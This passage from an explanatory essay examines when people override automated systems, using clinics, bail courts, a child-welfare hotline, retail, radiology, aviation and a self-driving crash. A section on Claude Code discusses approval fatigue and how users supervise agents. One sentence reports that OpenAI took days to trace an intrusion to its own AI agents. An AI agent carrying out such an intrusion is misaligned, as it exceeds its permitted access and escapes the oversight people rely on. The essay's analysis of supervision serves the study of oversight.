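*Could be due to chance.

The figures imply that clinicians still made a treatment error in about 49% of visits with AI Consult, compared with about 57% without it. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

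AI Consult ran silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, so Penda could count the warnings they would have received. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of some part of the record still gave a red warning. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference. Penda then had respected colleagues coach them, and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

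Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda was also making the warnings faster and more reliable. A visit left in red isn't necessarily a deliberate override, since the clinician may not have seen or read the warning. One infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings whose recommendations included oxygen. The pop-ups didn't yet appear reliably, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

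Pressing clinicians to clear red warnings could also make them follow wrong ones, which would lower the left-in-red rate without improving care. Clinicians who stopped checking whenever a green tick appeared would miss many errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final response on the diagnosis was red and in 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%.

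Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. The physicians did not know which group each note came from, which gives some protection against bias. A more serious weakness is that they saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

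How patients fared is a better test. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients by phone.

### The follow-up trial on patients

A second trial began in 16 Penda clinics four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it. It was therefore more independent of OpenAI than the first trial, although some of its authors work for Penda.

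The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that hadn't cleared up. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

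NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

The notes improved again, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. The odds were about 1.7 times as high for each. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, but the trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got antibiotics correctly, or in how clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics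 fell by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the model's cost of 4 cents per use.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings:

- They judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.
- Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.
- The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

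This looks like under-reliance, whereas many laboratory participants accepted wrong advice too often. Workload may be one reason. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour and that she finds about half of the recommendations helpful. She also said a yellow warning prompted her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to a heart defect being found. Another reason may be that nobody required clinicians in this trial to follow the advice or rewarded them for doing so.

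The review covered only red warnings, so it can't show how often AI Consult missed a serious problem. Neither trial measured how well GPT-4o performed without a clinician, so they can test augmentation but not synergy.

### A risk score for judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge may have to decide whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. Many courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal record. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore.

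Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), they wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, run by some of the same researchers. Judges in the Utah trial decided from written files, without a hearing.

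| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge was more lenient | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Judge was harsher | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |

In both places, seeing the score raised agreement by about six percentage points. Judges in Dane County agreed with the score in 70% of the cases where they hadn't seen it, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, mistakenly gives 70% as the rate at which judges who received the score followed it.

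Judges also continued to overrule the score often. In Dane County, the judge released 48% of the people for whom the score recommended bail. In Utah, judges imposed bail on 72% of the people whom the score recommended releasing. Following the score more often affected release rates differently because the Dane County judge had been more lenient than the score, while Utah's judges had been stricter. The share of people released without bail stayed at about 75% in Dane County and rose from 18% to 24% in Utah.

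### Were the decisions better?

A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by imposing bail on someone who would not have committed one without it. The second error can't be observed in any single case, because nobody learns what the person would have done if released.

Randomisation offers a way round this. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released. If judges who see the score release two more of these people per 100 cases, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on two fewer. So if both mistakes count equally:

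Change in mistakes = change in people released who offend − change in people released who don't offend

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The judge also didn't become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

No court let the score decide by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for the score alone. Even at the most favourable end of that range, using the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. For violent crime, it would also have led to more mistakes overall. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date.

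The judge with the score therefore did about as well as the judge alone, which is neither augmentation nor synergy. Both led to less unnecessary bail than the score alone would have. The score may have added too little to what the judge already knew. Replacing the score with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. But the analysis used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

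They also calculated that showing the score would help most if it were shown only for people with high ratings on all three risks, but this would have reduced mistakes about new crimes by only about one percentage point. This is weak support for giving advice selectively.

Utah's raw figures look more favourable to the score. Per 1,000 cases, judges who saw it released about 45 more people who weren't rearrested within two years and about 8 more who were. The score helped if setting unnecessary bail and releasing someone who is then rearrested are equally bad mistakes, but it did harm if the second is more than about five times as bad as the first.

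This is only a rough calculation, and Imai and colleagues warn that raw rearrest rates can't show whether the score improved decisions. They also object to judging a decision only by what people do when released without bail. Bail might prevent a crime, make no difference or make a crime more likely, and any of these could be true for a person the score rates as high-risk. They propose "triage scores" that would account for the likely outcome of each possible decision.

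Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is no sign that judges over-rely on them. That conclusion seems fair for these courts, but it might not hold for a system that gives detailed written reasons.

### Testing one choice at a time

None of these trials randomised the timing of the AI's advice, its explanation or the right to overrule it. Other studies have varied timing and explanation with professionals, for example by showing sleep scorers suggestions early or late, but they did so in research sessions, not patient care.

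Penda could run such a trial fairly easily, because it already controls which clinicians see AI Consult. It could give everyone the tool and randomly assign some clinicians to see red warnings immediately and others at the end of the visit. For a separate comparison, it could require half of the clinicians to write down a reason before dismissing a warning. Measuring the effect on patients' recovery would probably take far more than 100,000 patients. In a smaller trial, experts could still check how often clinicians accepted correct warnings and rejected incorrect ones.

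## Records of overrides in systems at work

Many courts, hospitals and shops already record when their staff overrule a system, so researchers can study overrides without spending months organising a trial. These records cover thousands of ordinary working decisions and show that people often override advice they would have done better to follow. The overrides that helped mostly came from people who had relevant information that the system lacked.

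### The outcome nobody sees

An override is good if the person's choice turns out better than the system's would have, but researchers can usually see only the outcome of the person's choice. In the bail trials, for example, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's mark on a scan, a cancer there may go unnoticed for years.

Leaving out the cases where a human overrode the algorithm biases estimates of how well it would have done. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, and a judge detains the 20 who seem most dangerous to her. If she is any good at spotting danger, the 80 she releases will behave better on average than all 100 would have. A researcher who judged the algorithm by those 80 alone would overestimate its performance.

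People may also override a recommendation because they want a different outcome, even if they agree with the prediction behind it. A strict judge might accept the algorithm's risk predictions but still want to detain more people than it recommends.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided both problems. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

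The method has three steps:

1. Match the release rates. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm, but ranks defendants the same way, will then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.
2. Estimate what would happen if everyone in that low-risk group went free. Defendants come before whichever judge is on duty, so judges working similar shifts see similar people. Some release nearly all of the group and others release fewer. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share she released, draw a straight line through the points and read off its value at 100%.
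3. Repeat this for other release rates, and count how many judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm at the same release rate. The researchers adjust this count for chance, because some judges handled few cases.

For example, the algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and the line for that group gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%. If a judge had also released just over 80% but chosen different people, and 17% of them had missed court or been arrested again, her overrides would have raised the misconduct rate by about three percentage points.

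By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although that figure is quite uncertain. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so luck doesn't explain all of the differences between them.

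The method depends on extending the line to 100%, but some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often didn't have to go far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues also calculate that if the judges had released every defendant, the misconduct rate (missing court or being arrested again) would have been 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among those they did release. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. Their decisions led to misconduct by about 13 of every 100 defendants, compared with almost 15 if everyone had been released.

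The judges had information the algorithm didn't use, such as the details of the charges and any concerns noted by court staff. But they generally decided from a written report, before speaking to the defendant. The result may not hold in other courts, and in the Dane County trial, following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed.

### What set the better judges apart

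The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, so a court couldn't have used override rates to identify the better ones. Experience, political affiliation and legal training didn't predict which judges were better either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Both groups gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used, such as whether the defendant was on probation. They differed in how they used everything else:

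- Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people about whom court staff had noted a specific concern, such as a threat to others, which did predict it.
- Sometimes a judge heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over their next four shifts, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants, none of whom had anything to do with that case. Better judges showed no clear change.
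- In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and better judges to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

Having extra information was therefore not enough, because the weaker judges had it too and made worse decisions with it.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They couldn't measure individual judges precisely, so the better group includes everyone whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those conditions prevented misconduct, part of these judges' success came from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behaviour more accurately.

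Pressure from outside the case also affects overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed.

Recommendations can also make leniency easier. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, an idea close to the fear of contradicting advice that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. A judge who releases someone on a system's advice may expect less blame if things go wrong. If so, some of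 the agreement with recommendations in court records reflects caution about blame more than a judgement about the defendant.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Unlike the bail algorithm, which worked as its designers intended, the software at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes calculated its scores wrongly. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the software has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that estimates the risk to the children. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the software marks the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

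A software fault made some database searches return zeros, for example for a family's past contact with the authorities. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. The table shows what happened to cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score | Staff chose to investigate | Investigated cases that led to services for the family |
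|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Staff investigated many more of the cases whose risk the software had understated, and those investigations were more likely to find a family in need of help.

They also resisted some false alarms, though they followed most of them. They investigated 57% of the cases that the screen wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all cases marked this way. Below the highest range of scores, they didn't clearly treat cases with overstated risk differently from cases with correct scores.

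De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff had heard the call and could still look at the county's records, which contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, so staff hired later might not do as well. The screen showed only a score. Showing the data behind it might have exposed the zeros, or might have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

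Staff could have produced this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong, because someone who ignored the software and decided from the call and the records would also investigate more of the cases with understated risk. But staff did pay some attention to the software. Among cases that the correct calculation would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the software was introduced to 71% afterwards.

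The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so staff aren't always right to disagree with a miscalculated one. A better check is whether the family later received services, but this is known only for families that staff chose to investigate. Most of the miscalculated scores were close to the correct ones, so the study can't show how well staff would cope with a system that was often badly wrong.

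### Merchants and new products

A retailer can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes more easily than a court, because it can sell a product in one store and withdraw it from another. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts chain. Software recommended removing certain parts from particular stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each part, the company followed the software in a random sample of stores and the merchants in the rest.

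The merchants' overrides lowered profit by 5.77% overall. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on established and declining ones. Chen and colleagues point out that new products have little sales history for software to learn from. A merchant might know that a car model is becoming popular before many of its owners need spare parts. For a part that has sold for ten years, the sales figures probably reflect most of what the merchant knows.

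People may do better by adjusting an algorithm's inputs than by overriding its output. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a later experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where merchants could change the sales forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with using the software alone. A merchant who expects higher demand can raise the forecast and let the software calculate how much stock to order. However, the two experiments concerned different decisions, so they don't prove that changing the inputs is better.

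Chen and colleagues describe similar advice from Ibrahim and colleagues for predicting how long an operation will take. A hospital should ask the surgeon how much to adjust the algorithm's estimate based on information the algorithm doesn't have, rather than ask for a separate prediction. The adjustment should then be used as an input to the algorithm.

Forecasters often adjust numbers without having useful information to add. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Reductions, especially large ones, usually improved a forecast, while increases were more likely to make it worse. Wishful thinking about sales or a fear of running out of stock could explain the difference. But more accurate forecasts don't always make more money,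 as the spare-parts experiment also showed, so a company should check how adjustments affect profit as well.

In court, at the hotline and in the shops, the useful overrides drew on relevant facts that the system lacked or had got wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish such facts from noise. A gang tattoo might help a judge predict a new crime, while a defendant's manner in court or the judge's tiredness probably won't. An algorithm that uses only criminal records would miss all three. So someone who overrides it because of "something the computer can't see" may be adding relevant facts or noise, and may find it hard to tell which.

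### Scans that only the AI flagged

In breast screening, several readers can examine the same scan, so researchers can compare what happens depending on which reader flags it. Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports on a Swedish-led study of 54,991 women screened in 2021 and 2022. Radiologists and an AI examined the scans, and anything either of them flagged went to a group of radiologists, who decided whether to call the woman back for tests.

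| Who flagged the scan | Women called back | Cancer found among them |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | not reported |

Murphy describes the cancer figures as shares of "positive exams", but they make sense only as shares of the women called back. The AI's figure is 22%, yet fewer than 5% of the women flagged only by the AI were called back. If the figures are shares of callbacks, 1,000 scans flagged by the AI alone led to 46 callbacks and about 10 cancer diagnoses, while 1,000 flagged by one radiologist alone led to 142 callbacks and about 5 diagnoses.

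The radiologists seem to have trusted a colleague's suspicion too much, the AI's too little, or both. But the figures don't show how many cancers they missed. They presumably called back the women whose AI-flagged scans looked most worrying, and the rest may have had far fewer cancers. To find out, researchers would have to test a random sample of the women who were sent home, or follow all of them for years. At consensus meetings, the radiologists could at least use the results they have, by comparing how often each kind of flag leads to a cancer with how often they call women back for it, and discussing any large difference.

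### Alerts that most doctors dismiss

Hospital software has warned doctors about risky prescriptions for decades, usually with fixed rules instead of AI. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that override rates ranged from 49% to 96%. Rates this high could mean that doctors are careless or that most of the alerts are useless.

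Finding out whether overrides are appropriate requires examining individual cases. Nanji and colleagues did this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode 77% of the alerts about patients' allergies and 78% of those about patients with poor kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides to be appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

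The two override rates were almost the same, but the hospital should respond to them differently. About 71% of all allergy alerts were rightly overridden (0.77 × 0.92), so it should improve those alerts, for instance by removing allergies that a patient no longer has. The kidney alerts were mostly right, so it should find out why doctors override them. Doctors may not understand the warning, or may see it only after they have chosen a dose.

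Bad alerts can also cause people to dismiss good ones, which is why Penda reduced the number of its red warnings. An override rate by itself doesn't measure whether the overrides corrected more errors than they caused, so it is a poor target for a hospital.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who work with AI agents have to judge actions as well as advice. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs computer programs. It originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of these requests. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention.

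The approval rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user refuses 30. She may have caught all ten or none. Researchers could find out only by identifying the dangerous requests or by planting harmless test requests that a careful user would refuse.

Users can also let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* presents Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy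 rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs lasted more than 40 minutes.

Experienced users therefore seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on interrupting the agent when they object. This may be a sensible use of attention, since users who don't have to click through routine requests can watch for unusual ones. But they may interrupt only after the agent has done something harmful, and in a 40-minute run they have to notice the problem without being asked.

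The higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users supervise better. They may give the agent harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Some interruptions probably prevent a mistake, while others only add an instruction the user forgot to give.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, even where news sites report them. Anthropic cites the 97% approval rate to support auto mode, which lets Claude Code skip many of the requests and is now the default on most plans. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it. To check whether people or the software catch more harmful actions, outside researchers would need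 access to the logs and a way to identify those actions.

### Skill after months with AI

The hotline staff could overrule a faulty score partly because they knew how to do the job without one. Bainbridge warned that operators lose such skills when a machine does the work, and a 2025 study of colonoscopy offers some evidence that this can happen to doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

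Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true drop could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

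Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the decline. They may have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when there were none. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure where the doctors looked.

The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. An AI that helps doctors find adenomas should have raised the rate, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

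Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would grow, level off or disappear with practice. A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to wait for the AI, then test the doctors in both groups without it on the same recorded examinations. Hospitals that already use such a system could schedule regular sessions without AI, which would keep doctors in practice and show whether their detection rates were falling.

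## Accident investigations

The Polish researchers compared detection rates across more than 2,000 colonoscopies but couldn't say what happened in any one of them. Accident investigators can use video, phone records and flight recorders to reconstruct a single failure second by second, but they can't say how often the same thing happens, because hardly anyone investigates journeys that end safely.

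When someone could have overruled a machine but didn't, or tried and failed, it helps to ask what they knew, what they had been told, how much time they had and whether the control worked. In a 2018 crash of a self-driving test car, the control worked but the operator wasn't watching the road. In two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, the pilots tried for minutes to counter the automation but didn't understand it or couldn't undo what it had done. A system on F-16 fighter jets avoids some of these problems by acting only when the pilot has almost run out of time to act.

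### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with an experimental self-driving system. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used data and video from the car to time the events in the final seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

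| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the car's lane. |
| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead. It is too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay begins. |
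| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends and an alert sounds. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h). |

The system had almost six seconds of data on the woman but never detected that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't calculate her path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

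Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than a set limit, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if this would prevent the crash completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

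By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and it needed about 21 metres to stop at full braking force. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The operator had three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. She therefore knew that it could fail, but she got no warning that it was failing until 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

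The control worked, since braking or turning the wheel switched the system off immediately. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. That is close to the average in simulator experiments, but the final alert gave her only 0.2 seconds. She could have stopped the car at any time during the trip but didn't know that she needed to. People can't use a right to stop a system until they know that it must be stopped. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI did not trace an intrusion to its own AI agents until days after it happened.

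### Why nobody was watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with their complacency among the contributing factors.

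Complacency here means watching a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails, which agrees with Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. But the operator had started streaming before the car reached a public road, so she was distracted more by choice than by a gradual loss of attention. The investigation can't show how many other operators would have been watching.

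Uber had removed several safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive operator. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events, and could have noticed the woman or the phone. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, usually after someone reported a problem.

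Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's path. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

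When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay, kept Volvo's braking active and put a second person back in the car. A camera alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. These changes address the failures investigators found, but a single crash can't show which of them would prevent the most deaths.

### What 737 MAX pilots knew

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later and killed 157. On both planes, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

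MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It is still relevant to AI because a person overriding any automated system must recognise the fault and have a control that works in time. Fixed rules should make this easier, since someone who knows them can predict what the system will do next.

Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it worked like this:

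1. A sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it is too large, the wing can lose lift.
2. If the angle passes a threshold while the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moves part of the tail to push the nose down.
3. The pilots can stop or reverse this movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels.
4. If the sensor still shows a high angle five seconds after they stop, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

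A fault was more dangerous because MCAS could activate repeatedly. Suppose MCAS moves the tail by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse only 2 degrees. After five rounds, the tail is 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as after one uncorrected activation. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but their last few corrections were incomplete.

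Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that pilots were largely unaware of MCAS before the Lion Air crash. The flight data are consistent with this. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which should have kept MCAS from acting, but then retracted them, and MCAS started again. They probably didn't know that the flaps made a difference.

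The faulty sensor also produced misleading signs of other problems. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have pointed to the cause, but it didn't work on about 80% of the 737 MAX fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler.

On the flight before the crash, a different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault and landed safely. The captain noticed that the plane was automatically trimming nose-down and used two cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again for the rest of the flight. This shows that recovery was possible, but not how many crews would have managed it. Investigators might never have examined this flight if the plane had not crashed on the next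 one.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it immediately, with a response time of about four seconds, according to CBS News. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal reports but did not tell airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, and was not legally required to tell them.

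Boeing's simulator tests for the safety assessment also made the fault easier to recognise than it was on the accident flights. The tests simulated the tail movement MCAS would have caused, but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots faced one clear problem without the shaking column and conflicting readings. Their responses couldn't show how quickly a crew would find the right procedure among several alarms.

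Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification didn't require a second sensor as a safeguard, so the assumed human response helped justify a simpler design.

An unfinished FAA review found that Boeing had met all the certification requirements but implied that the assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020). FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian plane crashed.

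### A control that wasn't enough

The Ethiopian crew should have had better information, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition contained a description of the symptoms of a faulty sensor and instructions to set the switches to cut-out and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them soon after the second activation.

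However, the tail was still out of position, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The pilots now had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, which can be very hard at high speed because of the force of the air on the tail. Meanwhile, they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, so the motor was probably connected again. The crew may have wanted to use it to move the tail, although the NTSB gives no reason. Five seconds after these inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the plane began its final dive. The override had stopped MCAS from moving the tail but had not reversed the movements it had already made, and the quickest way to reverse them required turning the motor back on.

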